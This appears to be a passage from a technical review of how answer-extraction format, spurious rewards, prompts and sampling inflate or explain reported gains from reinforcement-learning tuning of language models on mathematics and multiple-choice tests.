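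Lyu splits a gain in accuracy into two parts. Let $h$ be an extractor copied from public code, and let $\omega$ be a fixed extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or in an explicit statement such as "the answer is B". The reported gain and the fixed-extractor gain are

$$g_{\mathrm{rep}} = \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{RL}, h) - \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{base}, h), \qquad g_{\mathrm{fix}} = \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{RL}, \omega) - \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{base}, \omega).$$

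The format gain is $g_{\mathrm{rep}} - g_{\mathrm{fix}}$, and the format share is the format gain divided by $g_{\mathrm{rep}}$. Both $g_{\mathrm{rep}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{fix}}$ come from the same stored outputs, so neither model has to run again.

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain from RL is 30.6 points with the box-only extractors and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The difference of 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, is the format gain. Other public extractors give very different results on the same outputs.

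| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or an explicit statement | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points probably overstates the gain. Each model gave 500 outputs, and the fixed extractor could not read an answer in 56 from the base model and 7 from the RL model. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Counting these 43 as correct raises the base model's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.0%, about a point below the RL model's 88.2% with the fixed extractor. Lyu also had language models read the responses to 80 of the questions, and they judged both the base and RL models right on 90% of them.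 RL may have changed almost nothing on this test except where the model writes its answer.

### The pooled result for four 7B pairs

Lyu pooled results from three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options) and ARC-Challenge. The RL training had rewarded only mathematics, so gains on these tests would normally count as evidence of transfer. The pool covers four pairs of models, each pairing a base model of about 7 billion parameters with its RL-trained successor. It includes only comparisons where the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read both models' answers.

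The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share was 82%, but including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowered it to 75%.

To check the fixed extractor, Lyu used two language models to extract answers from 2,720 of the responses and a third to resolve disagreements. The models were given the question and one response, but not the correct answer or which model had written the response. Their extractions gave a format share of 77%. When the fixed extractor found a letter, theirs matched it 98.6% of the time. When it found none, they often found an answer, which was correct more often for the RL models (52%) than for the base models (39%), so the fixed extractor slightly understates the real gain.

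This check was inconclusive by the criteria Lyu set in advance, because the sample was too small to show that the readers and the extractor agree closely. All three readers were Claude models, and no person has read the responses.

The gap arises because the two kinds of model put their answers in different places. Across six pairs, 26.6% of the base models' readable outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the RL models'. Most of the other base-model outputs stated the answer in a sentence. Long responses cut off before the final answer don't explain this, since the difference was wider, 34.7% against 81.9%, on questions where neither model reached the length limit.

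In mathematics, by contrast, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs on MATH-500 and GSM8K contained a box both before and after RL. In the comparisons that showed a clear improvement, the gain averaged 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. So RL did produce more correct answers on the kind of problem used in training, and almost none of that gain depended on where the answer appeared.

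### Where the format share is smaller

The 82% format share did not hold for a larger pair of models. It was 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%) for Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with DAPO, another RL recipe. The 32B base model already used a box in 99.2% of its outputs when the prompt asked for one, and the DAPO model used one in only 14.8% when the prompt did not ask, so training had created little difference in format for an extractor to misread. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7B and below. But the pair also differs from the others in training recipe and developer, so size may not be the reason.

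The share also depends on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on MMLU, the share was 88% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86% when it did not. It was 31% in a pilot that replaced the model's default system message with a request for a boxed letter.

Lyu's figures indicate that RL mainly taught the model to state an answer at all, although that 31% might suggest that most of the gain was better reasoning. The fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of the base model's pilot outputs and 75.8% of the RL model's. Among those outputs, the two models were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. If the base model had given a readable answer as often as the RL model, at its own 55.8% accuracy, 11.7 of the 12.4 points gained under the fixed extractor would have disappeared. Stating an answer more often is useful, but the formula for format gain does not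 count it as format, so the fixed-extractor gain should not be read as a measure of reasoning.

A more flexible extractor also reduces format's share of the gain. Format gain made up 56% of the gain measured with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, compared with about 84% for the two extractors that read only boxes. Nearly all of the gain behind the 82% figure came from extractors that look for a box first. Lyu chose to pair those extractors with these tests, while the repositories that supplied the extractors mostly use other tests.

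Three of the four pairs, all with Qwen base models, account for 98.5% of the pooled gain. A small pilot on Llama-3.1-8B shows that RL can also make answers harder to extract. With the fixed extractor, the RL model scored 19 points below its base model on 100 questions, mainly because the extractor could parse fewer of the RL model's answers. Among the parsed answers, the RL model's were correct slightly more often.

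Lyu also cannot determine whether the effect is specific to tests outside mathematics or common to multiple-choice tests in general, because the results for multiple-choice mathematics were too unstable.

### Published gains and weak baselines

Lyu generated new outputs from released models, with different prompts and sampling settings from those behind the published scores, so *Same Answer, New Box* does not break down any published gain. The table shows the MMLU gains published with SimpleRL-Zoo beside three readings of the outputs Lyu generated with the prompt that asks for a boxed answer.

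| Base model | Published gain | Fixed extractor | Box only | Qwen2.5-Math extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +18.6 | +3.8 | +31.8 | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +8.4 | +5.8 | +28.4 | −0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +6.6 | +1.0 | −2.8 | −4.6 |

SimpleRL-Zoo describes its evaluation script as based on the Qwen2.5-Math script, which also reads letters in the text. On Lyu's outputs, that extractor gives a loss for all three pairs, so the real part of the published gains can't be found by subtracting 82%.

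The baseline may matter more. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the published MMLU scores are 38.0% before RL and 56.6% after. With Lyu's fixed extractor, they are 53.6% and 57.4%. The two evaluations differ by less than 1 point for the RL model but by almost 16 points for the base model. They used different questions and settings, but a low base model score under one set-up can make RL look much more effective than it was.

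In their essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model accuracies reported in seven RL papers with figures from the models' official releases and from a standardised evaluation. In most cases the papers reported lower accuracies, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that answer format and parsing are among the reasons.

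Some of the official figures come from prompts with worked examples, which the RL papers did not use. Chandak and colleagues accept that this comparison is not entirely fair, but argue that if RL really improves reasoning, it should at least beat worked examples, which require no training. That is a reasonable minimum for a claim about reasoning, but the comparison does not show how much of a gain is due to format, because worked examples can help with both the format and the task. When a paper leaves out its evaluation settings, Chandak and colleagues also have to guess at the cause.

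Many evaluations leave room for such errors. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain. At least 13 came from extracting an answer from generated text, and one came from comparing the probabilities of the options, which rules out this kind of format gain. The releases do not describe how the other three were produced.

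### Prompt sensitivity caused by scoring

An answer extractor can also make a model look sensitive to its prompt. Lyu cites *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which traces much reported prompt sensitivity to heuristic scoring, including rigid matching of extracted answers. If one prompt leads a model to write "B" and another leads it to write "the second option", a strict scorer records a change in accuracy even though the answer is the same. In an extreme case, Mehta reports that Phi-4's accuracy fell to 0.7% when it put its output inside a code fence.

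This can distort a comparison of format sensitivity before and after tuning. In Lyu's MMLU results for Qwen2.5-7B, the gain from RL measured with the box-only extractor is 44.8 points when the prompt does not mention a box and 28.4 when it asks for one, so asking for a box helped the base model by 16.4 points more than it helped the RL model. A researcher using that extractor could conclude that RL made the model much less dependent on the instruction. With the fixed extractor, the gains are 3.0 and 5.8 points, so the request helped the RL model slightly more than the base model.

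With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the box-only extractor errs in the opposite direction. Under that extractor, asking for a box appears to help the RL model 9.8 points more than the base model, but under the fixed extractor the difference is 0.8 points. The pattern may differ because this model's default system message already asks for a box. In both cases, most of the apparent change in prompt sensitivity comes from the choice of extractor.

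A learned answer format can also interfere with a later instruction, as Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) claim in the title of their paper, *Learned reporting preferences in RLVR can conflict with the current request*. According to Lyu, they trained models with GRPO and scored them with a strict and a lenient scorer, using human judgements as a check. Most of the gain under the strict scorer came from the models' strict accuracy rising towards their lenient accuracy. They tested the models in the same domain as the training, so a format gain can occur in mathematics too when the base model does not yet follow the required format.

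In Lyu's results, the simple-evals extractor gave the RL model exactly 0% in 14 of 25 comparisons on tests outside mathematics, because the extractor looks for a line that begins "Answer:" and the model put its answers in boxes. Neither of Lyu's prompts requested that line, so the scores don't show the model disobeying an instruction. They do show that a formatting habit that raises the score under one extractor can reduce it to zero under another.

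A developer can check for these problems with little extra work by reporting how often the extractor finds an answer in the base model's outputs, and by scoring the same outputs with a second extractor. If the two extractors disagree mainly about the base model, much of the gain probably comes from format.

### Rewards for a box and rewards at random

Training a model on format alone is another way to estimate how much format contributes. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards. One gave 1 to any response with a non-empty box, whether or not the answer inside was right. Others rewarded the untrained model's most common answer, rewarded only answers known to be wrong, or gave 1 or 0 at random.

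| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| Chance | +21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | +13.8 |

The reward for a box produced a gain of 13.8 points, a little under half the 29.1 points from the reward for correct answers. The random reward did not depend on boxes or correct answers, yet it produced a larger gain than the box reward, so the 29.1 points can't be divided into 13.8 from format and 15.3 from reasoning.

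Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes its reasoning as Python code without running it. Before RL, about 65% of the model's responses used code reasoning, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the spurious rewards, around 90% or more of responses used it.

The change in style can explain only part of the gain. With 65% code responses, the two accuracies give an overall accuracy of 49.4%. If the share of code rose to 90% and each style stayed as accurate as before, overall accuracy would rise about 8 points to 57.6%. Even a complete switch to code would add only 11.5 points, compared with the 21.4 gained from random rewards. This calculation may overstate the effect of style, because the model may tend to write code for easier problems. The rest of the gain must come from higher accuracy within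 one or both styles, possibly in part because final answers became clearer.

Similarly, models in *Echo Chamber* settled on one output format during RL, but their reward depended on correct answers, so it could directly reinforce the more accurate format.

### Explanations for the gain from random rewards

Random rewards should raise a response's probability as often as they lower it. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance in favour of what the model already tends to do. The usual clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. If that probability is 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never stops the token's probability from rising, but it does stop it from falling much below 0.72. As a result, a token that the model already prefers can become more likely even when the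 reward carries no information.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this explanation and two others. One is contamination: the model saw the test questions before RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that the strength of the starting model matters more, because the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

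According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the training prompt matters. It reports an experiment that trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on sequences of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy after training differed sharply between the two, although neither prompt contained a problem to solve. The paper proposes that the instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

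These gains depend heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, which was written after Qwen2.5-Math's training data ended, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The MATH-500 results are therefore good evidence that a Qwen model can improve on that test without learning which answers are right, but weak evidence that format explains half of what RLVR does in general.

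### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem, repeated to fill each batch. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

One training problem was to find the speed of the wind on a sail. The model had very little mathematics to learn from it. Even untrained, it usually completed every step before the last, a cube root whose value is about 12.7, and it gave that value in 57.8% of samples. The answer key lists 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly inaccurate answer.

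Wang and colleagues say that the gain from training on some problems may come mainly from fixing the format of the model's answers, and that this accounts for a similarly large part of the gain from the full set. They ran a separate experiment with a format-only reward, which Lyu summarises as recovering most of the one-example gain. They also gained 27.4 points with no reward for the outcome, using only a term that encouraged more varied outputs.

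Other results are harder to explain by format. When trained on another single problem, the model soon answered it correctly almost every time, but its average over six maths tests rose by a further 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Learning to put answers in a box should take far fewer steps. Something else about the model's reasoning or output probably kept changing, such as the length of its responses or how often it checked its work, both of which increased during training.

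Training on that problem also raised accuracy outside mathematics, from 30.2% to 33.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 48.0% to 55.8% on ARC-Easy. Given Lyu's results, gains of this size on multiple-choice tests need to be checked with a second answer extractor before anyone treats them as transfer of reasoning.

### Better prompts and practice for the base model

If a base model lacks only a way of answering, a better prompt should recover some of the gain from tuning without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the Spurious Rewards team on the same experiments, reports that adding designers' placeholder text to the prompt raised untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Adding "Let's solve this using Python" raised it by 15.0 points.

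Meaningless text thus improved performance nearly as much as training with random rewards did. This shows that the default prompt is a poor baseline for this model, though it doesn't prove that both work in the same way. A study using only one prompt therefore can't separate what RL taught the model from the base model's weakness with that prompt. Shao and colleagues report that their main results hold under several prompts.

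Part of the gain seems to remain under such controls. Lyu cites two 2026 studies that control each model's prompt format and still find some improvement: *Reachability Is Not Realization*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, and *Pass@k Is Not a Property of a Model*, by Chilaka, Patel and colleagues.

A stronger control puts the base model and its tuned versions through the same training before testing them. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, first train each model with GRPO on one question with a known answer. They then train it on the test questions without the answer key, rewarding responses that agree with the model's own most common answer.

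They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of models tuned from it for reasoning with RLVR, SFT or both. In the published scores, the tuned models beat the base model by an average of 27.07 points, but after practice the gap almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained to imitate a much stronger model and kept a consistent lead.

The Llama model Oat-Zero-3B and its base model have published MATH-500 scores of 50.0% and 0.6%. After practice, they scored 46.3% and 40.5%, so the gap fell from 49.4 points to 5.75. Nearly all of the change came from the base model's higher score, and its published score of 0.6% suggests that it had hardly been giving usable answers before.

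Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. Their method doesn't fully support this, because the practice they give base models is itself RL. It uses a single labelled example and majority voting, both of which had already produced large gains on Qwen models in experiments by Wang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues. If RL improves reasoning, practice could give the base models the same improvement that the tuned models already had, which would also explain why the gap closed. The result shows that base models can catch up with very little labelled data, but not that they learn only format.

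When Wang and Heckel trained the models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models were not simply memorising the questions. Training also made the models' rankings more consistent across tests. The correlation between their rankings on GSM8K, where they write a number, and MathQA, where they choose an option, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

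Majority voting can also create an answer bias. On a test of medical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled question and trained with voting alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B then diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. A model that always gives the same diagnosis always agrees with its own majority, so the reward was perfect. The consistency reward in Permutation-Aware GRPO has the same weakness, but that method also rewards correct answers, which counteracts it.

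### What carries over to preference tuning

None of these experiments measures the format gain from preference tuning with PPO or DPO. Lyu's selection rule excluded models that had gone through SFT before RL or DPO, as most chat models have. SFT usually teaches a model a consistent answer format, which may leave less for a later stage to fix.

RLVR directly rewards a model for putting its answer where the checking program looks for it. Preference tuning may instead teach the model to favour bold text, lists or a friendly closing sentence. These habits could make the answer easier or harder for an extractor to find, causing a false gain or a false loss in the score.

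DPO can raise a model's score by changing the format of its answers. He and colleagues used DPO to train a model on layout alone, and an extractor that looked for the opening bracket would have recorded an improvement that had little to do with which answers the model chose. The published OLMo 2 checkpoints allow a more realistic test, because the 7B model's GSM8K score rose by 8 points at the DPO stage. Scoring the stored outputs of the SFT and DPO checkpoints with two extractors would show how much of that rise depends on where the answers appear.

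The results with random rewards transfer less readily to preference tuning. DPO samples no responses during training and has no clipping, so the mechanism Shao and colleagues propose cannot operate in it. PPO-based preference tuning does use clipping, which could in principle strengthen the model's existing tendencies through that mechanism. But its reward model also gives every response an informative score, and no one has measured how much clipping adds to that score's effect.

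## Sampling and internal evidence on whether reasoning changed

Scoring the same outputs with a second extractor can show that part of an improvement comes from formatting, but not whether the rest comes from new reasoning. A model may be right more often because it can solve more problems, or because it now reliably produces solutions it used to find only occasionally. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by sampling the base model many times per problem, and by changing its internal features or a few of its tokens. Nearly all of this work concerns RLVR on mathematics, not preference tuning.

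### Many attempts by the base model

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If researchers draw $n$ responses to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which they then average over all the problems in a test.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of its responses and the second in 2%, while the RL model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. RL has raised pass@1 from 11% to 45% but lowered pass@100, which allows 100 attempts per problem, from 93% to 50%.

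Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with their SimpleRL-Zoo versions on six maths tests. The RL models led at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the RL model solved.

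Yue and colleagues trained models with six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and measured the gap between each RL model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems from the training source, the gap varied little across algorithms, from 42.6 to 43.9 points. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k measured.

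They also argue that the RL models' reasoning already exists in the base models, partly because the RL model's responses had low perplexity under the base model. This evidence covers only two problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a response, so a response can have low perplexity even if it contains a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely produce.

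### Prompts, decoding and lucky guesses in pass@k

Yue and colleagues gave the base and RL-trained models the same prompt without worked examples, usually the one from RL training. The base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical text. If a base model solves a problem in half its responses, but the extractor can parse only a tenth of those correct responses, its pass@1 is 5%. Its pass@256 is still practically 100%, because one parsed success is enough. Format can therefore explain part of the RL models' lead at small k, but not why they fall behind at large k.

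Decoding matters because RL usually makes a model's responses more alike, so extra attempts add less. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, which helped slightly at large k but did not close the gap between the two models. The effect of penalizing movement away from the reference model is less clear. In their experiment, adding a penalty with a β of 0.001 sharply lowered pass@128, whereas in *Echo Chamber* a stronger penalty kept pass@64 stable.

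Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. On a four-option test, 16 guesses would include it 99% of the time, which makes pass@k nearly useless for multiple choice. This favours the base model, because its more varied answers give it more chances to guess correctly.

To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL model's 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too few problems to rule out that guessing contributed substantially. Guessing is less of a concern for their coding results, since a program is unlikely to pass a set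 of tests by luck.

The length limit also affects the result, because a model that runs out of tokens before answering looks the same as one that can't solve the problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates gains in pass@1 into finishing in time, answering more reliably and solving new problems. It counts a problem as new only if the base model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. By that test, RL "rarely" helps a model solve new problems, according to the paper's title. The test can overcount new problems, because a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time would still fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

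### One set of features for a whole training run

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few of the thousands of features it has learned. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active. Separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, so it is hard to follow one feature through the language model's training.

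Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this by training one autoencoder on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run and applying it unchanged to each checkpoint. The checkpoints included the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned.

Over 600 training steps, RL mainly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. It weakened features for the objects and units in the problems. Du and colleagues call the strengthened features formatting scaffolds. That label is less certain for arithmetic operators, which are also part of the calculation. They measured most of these changes at the last token of the prompt, just before the response begins, so they could have missed changes that occur later in the reasoning.

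To test whether the strengthened features affect the output, they added them to the starting model's activations as it wrote.

| Model | Right, in the required wrapper | Right, in any format | Uses the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Model after the short RL run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced RL's effect, but that effect was mostly on format. The differences in the middle column are well within the margin of error.

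Longer training seems to have improved the answers too. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the model answered 40.8% of questions correctly in at least one format, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in the same comparison. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions. With that many questions, the increase is a little under two standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent, so it is suggestive evidence of better reasoning.

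Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, then sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved 60% of them within 4 attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. But they had selected problems the model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. With sampling, the original model was right in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so the result provides little evidence about harder problems.

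### Removing and injecting the reasoning features

Du and colleagues looked for features involved in arithmetic reasoning, using criteria such as high activity in rare correct responses and on difficult maths problems. They then ablated these features, removing their contribution from the RL model's activations. Accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing random sets had almost no effect. Removing the reasoning features barely changed scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, so the loss was specific to mathematics.

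The ablation shows that the RL model needs these features, but it doesn't show that RL created them, because a model that had learned arithmetic before RL would need them too.

The reverse experiment mostly failed. Holding the same features at a high level in the model before RL raised its accuracy by 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. Du and colleagues observed that the features stayed active throughout the RL model's responses but faded during the original model's. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which a fixed addition cannot imitate. RL may have taught the model to sustain it. But the addition may also have been too crude, so its failure doesn't show that RL added a new ability.

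Two other studies found limited internal change. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's final output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), Cai, Cao and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of the change to each weight matrix and recovered about 99% of the RL models' performance. A small internal change can still have a large effect on a model's output, so neither result settles what the model gained.

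### Openings that elicit reasoning

If the base model can already reason, a small change to its text may be enough to make it reason. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed only the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. (A different Wang led the work on a single training example.) The opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, and "Alright" followed by a comma for Qwen3-14B.

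They found these openings without an answer key. For each model, they took 20 openings it was likely to produce, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 maths problems, and chose the opening whose continuations agreed most on the final answer.

| Model | Base, MATH-500 | Base with fixed opening, MATH-500 | Probability of opening before RL | Probability of opening after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42% | 78% | 0.14 | 0.65 |
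| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 87% | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The released RL version of Olmo-3-7B scored 75%, slightly less than the base model with the fixed opening. Wang and colleagues compared the token probabilities of base and RL models in separate GRPO runs. The models differed most in their first two tokens. After that, they gave similar probabilities to each next token, given the same preceding text.

Longer responses don't fully explain the gain. The opening lengthened Olmo's responses from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses twice as long and scored below the base model with no fixed opening.

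The openings seem to work because of what followed them in the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's later pretraining data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated this stage of training. When they fixed "Chicken" as the opening word, accuracy on MATH-500 was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt raised accuracy about as much as "Think step by step" did.

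A base model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the prompt leads to an opening associated with reasoning. RL makes such an opening likely without help from the prompt, which could make the model less sensitive to prompt format. Wang and colleagues did not test this across formats, and they found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Borrowing a few of the RL model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether the choices after the opening also matter. They generated text one token at a time, running both Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO on the text so far. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the GRPO model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

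The table gives results on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same start, base model's top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

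Taking about 4% of tokens from the RL model recovered 90.5% of the RL gain in pass@1. Those tokens still number about 250 in a typical response, and choosing them requires running the RL model at every step. Taking only the opening from the RL model recovered 35% of the gain.

Format seems to explain little of this gain. About 12% of the base model's responses had no final answer, but even if it had answered those as accurately as the rest, its pass@1 would have been only about 11.4%. In the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined, about 16% of the borrowed tokens were mathematical markup, headers or punctuation, while 75% were ordinary words. These counts don't show which tokens mattered, but the failure of the "Wait" rule suggests that the RL model's choices depend on context and that copying its characteristic wording is not enough.

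The opening mattered much less here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, a shorter length limit and a different set of RL problems. Their RL model may also have learned more beyond the opening, but neither study varied these factors one at a time.

### More likely solutions or new ones

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce. The results with openings and the finding that the base model could solve all 29 of Du and colleagues' problems fit this view, but the token experiment complicates it. With 256 attempts per problem, the base and RL models each solved about 61% to 62% of the AIME problems, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. This improvement is statistically clear relative to the RL model but not the base model.

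The RL model's own pass@k can therefore understate the value of what it learned, since its choices were more useful when combined with the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove RL created solutions the base model could never produce. Some of the extra successes could also be lucky guesses, because the combined method gave more varied answers than the RL model did.

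Much of the disagreement is about when a base model "already has" a solution. A language model gives every response some probability, so in that sense it already has both a solution that appears once in four attempts and one that appears once in a billion. Even one success in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right, so making that success reliable improves the model without giving it a new ability.

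The limit that Yue and colleagues observed may also come from current training methods. If every sampled response to a problem is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives the model nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and claims that a suitable curriculum can extend the range of problems the model can solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning hard problems can also extend this range, but that the model forgets easier problems in the process. Pass@k can then fall on heavily trained subjects and rise on others, where the model forgets less.

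### Transfer from mathematics to other subjects

A gain on subjects outside the training data would be harder to explain as practice on one kind of problem. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 released models and found that those tuned with RL transferred better than those tuned with SFT. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems, one with SFT on a larger model's correct solutions and the other with RL, using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

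| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT on step-by-step solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the RL model on other reasoning, but the model's four scores average 51.0. The RL model still leads in every column, which is consistent with Chu and colleagues' results on new rules. But the comparison does not isolate the algorithm's effect, because the SFT model imitated another model's text while the RL model learned from its own.

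Some of the apparent transfer may also come from better handling of format. On ACPBench, a planning test, the base model scored 10.7, the SFT model 68.6 and the RL model 65.4. Both tuned models were trained on maths, so such large gains in planning suggest that the base model was not giving usable answers. Without ACPBench, the average on other reasoning tests rises by about 10 points after RL and 1 point after SFT, which strengthens the case for RL.

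The SFT model's drops in score look suspicious for the same reason. Its score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented facts, fell from 35.7 to 2.3. If the answers are "yes" or "no", as is usual for this test, 2.3 is far below what guessing would give.

Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to larger changes inside the SFT model. On maths problems, the SFT model's average hidden state moved more than twice as far from the base model's as the RL model's did. But on the non-reasoning tests, where the scores differ most, the distances were nearly equal, at 38.2 and 36.9. An answer format that the scorer could not parse would explain the low scores better than these distances do.
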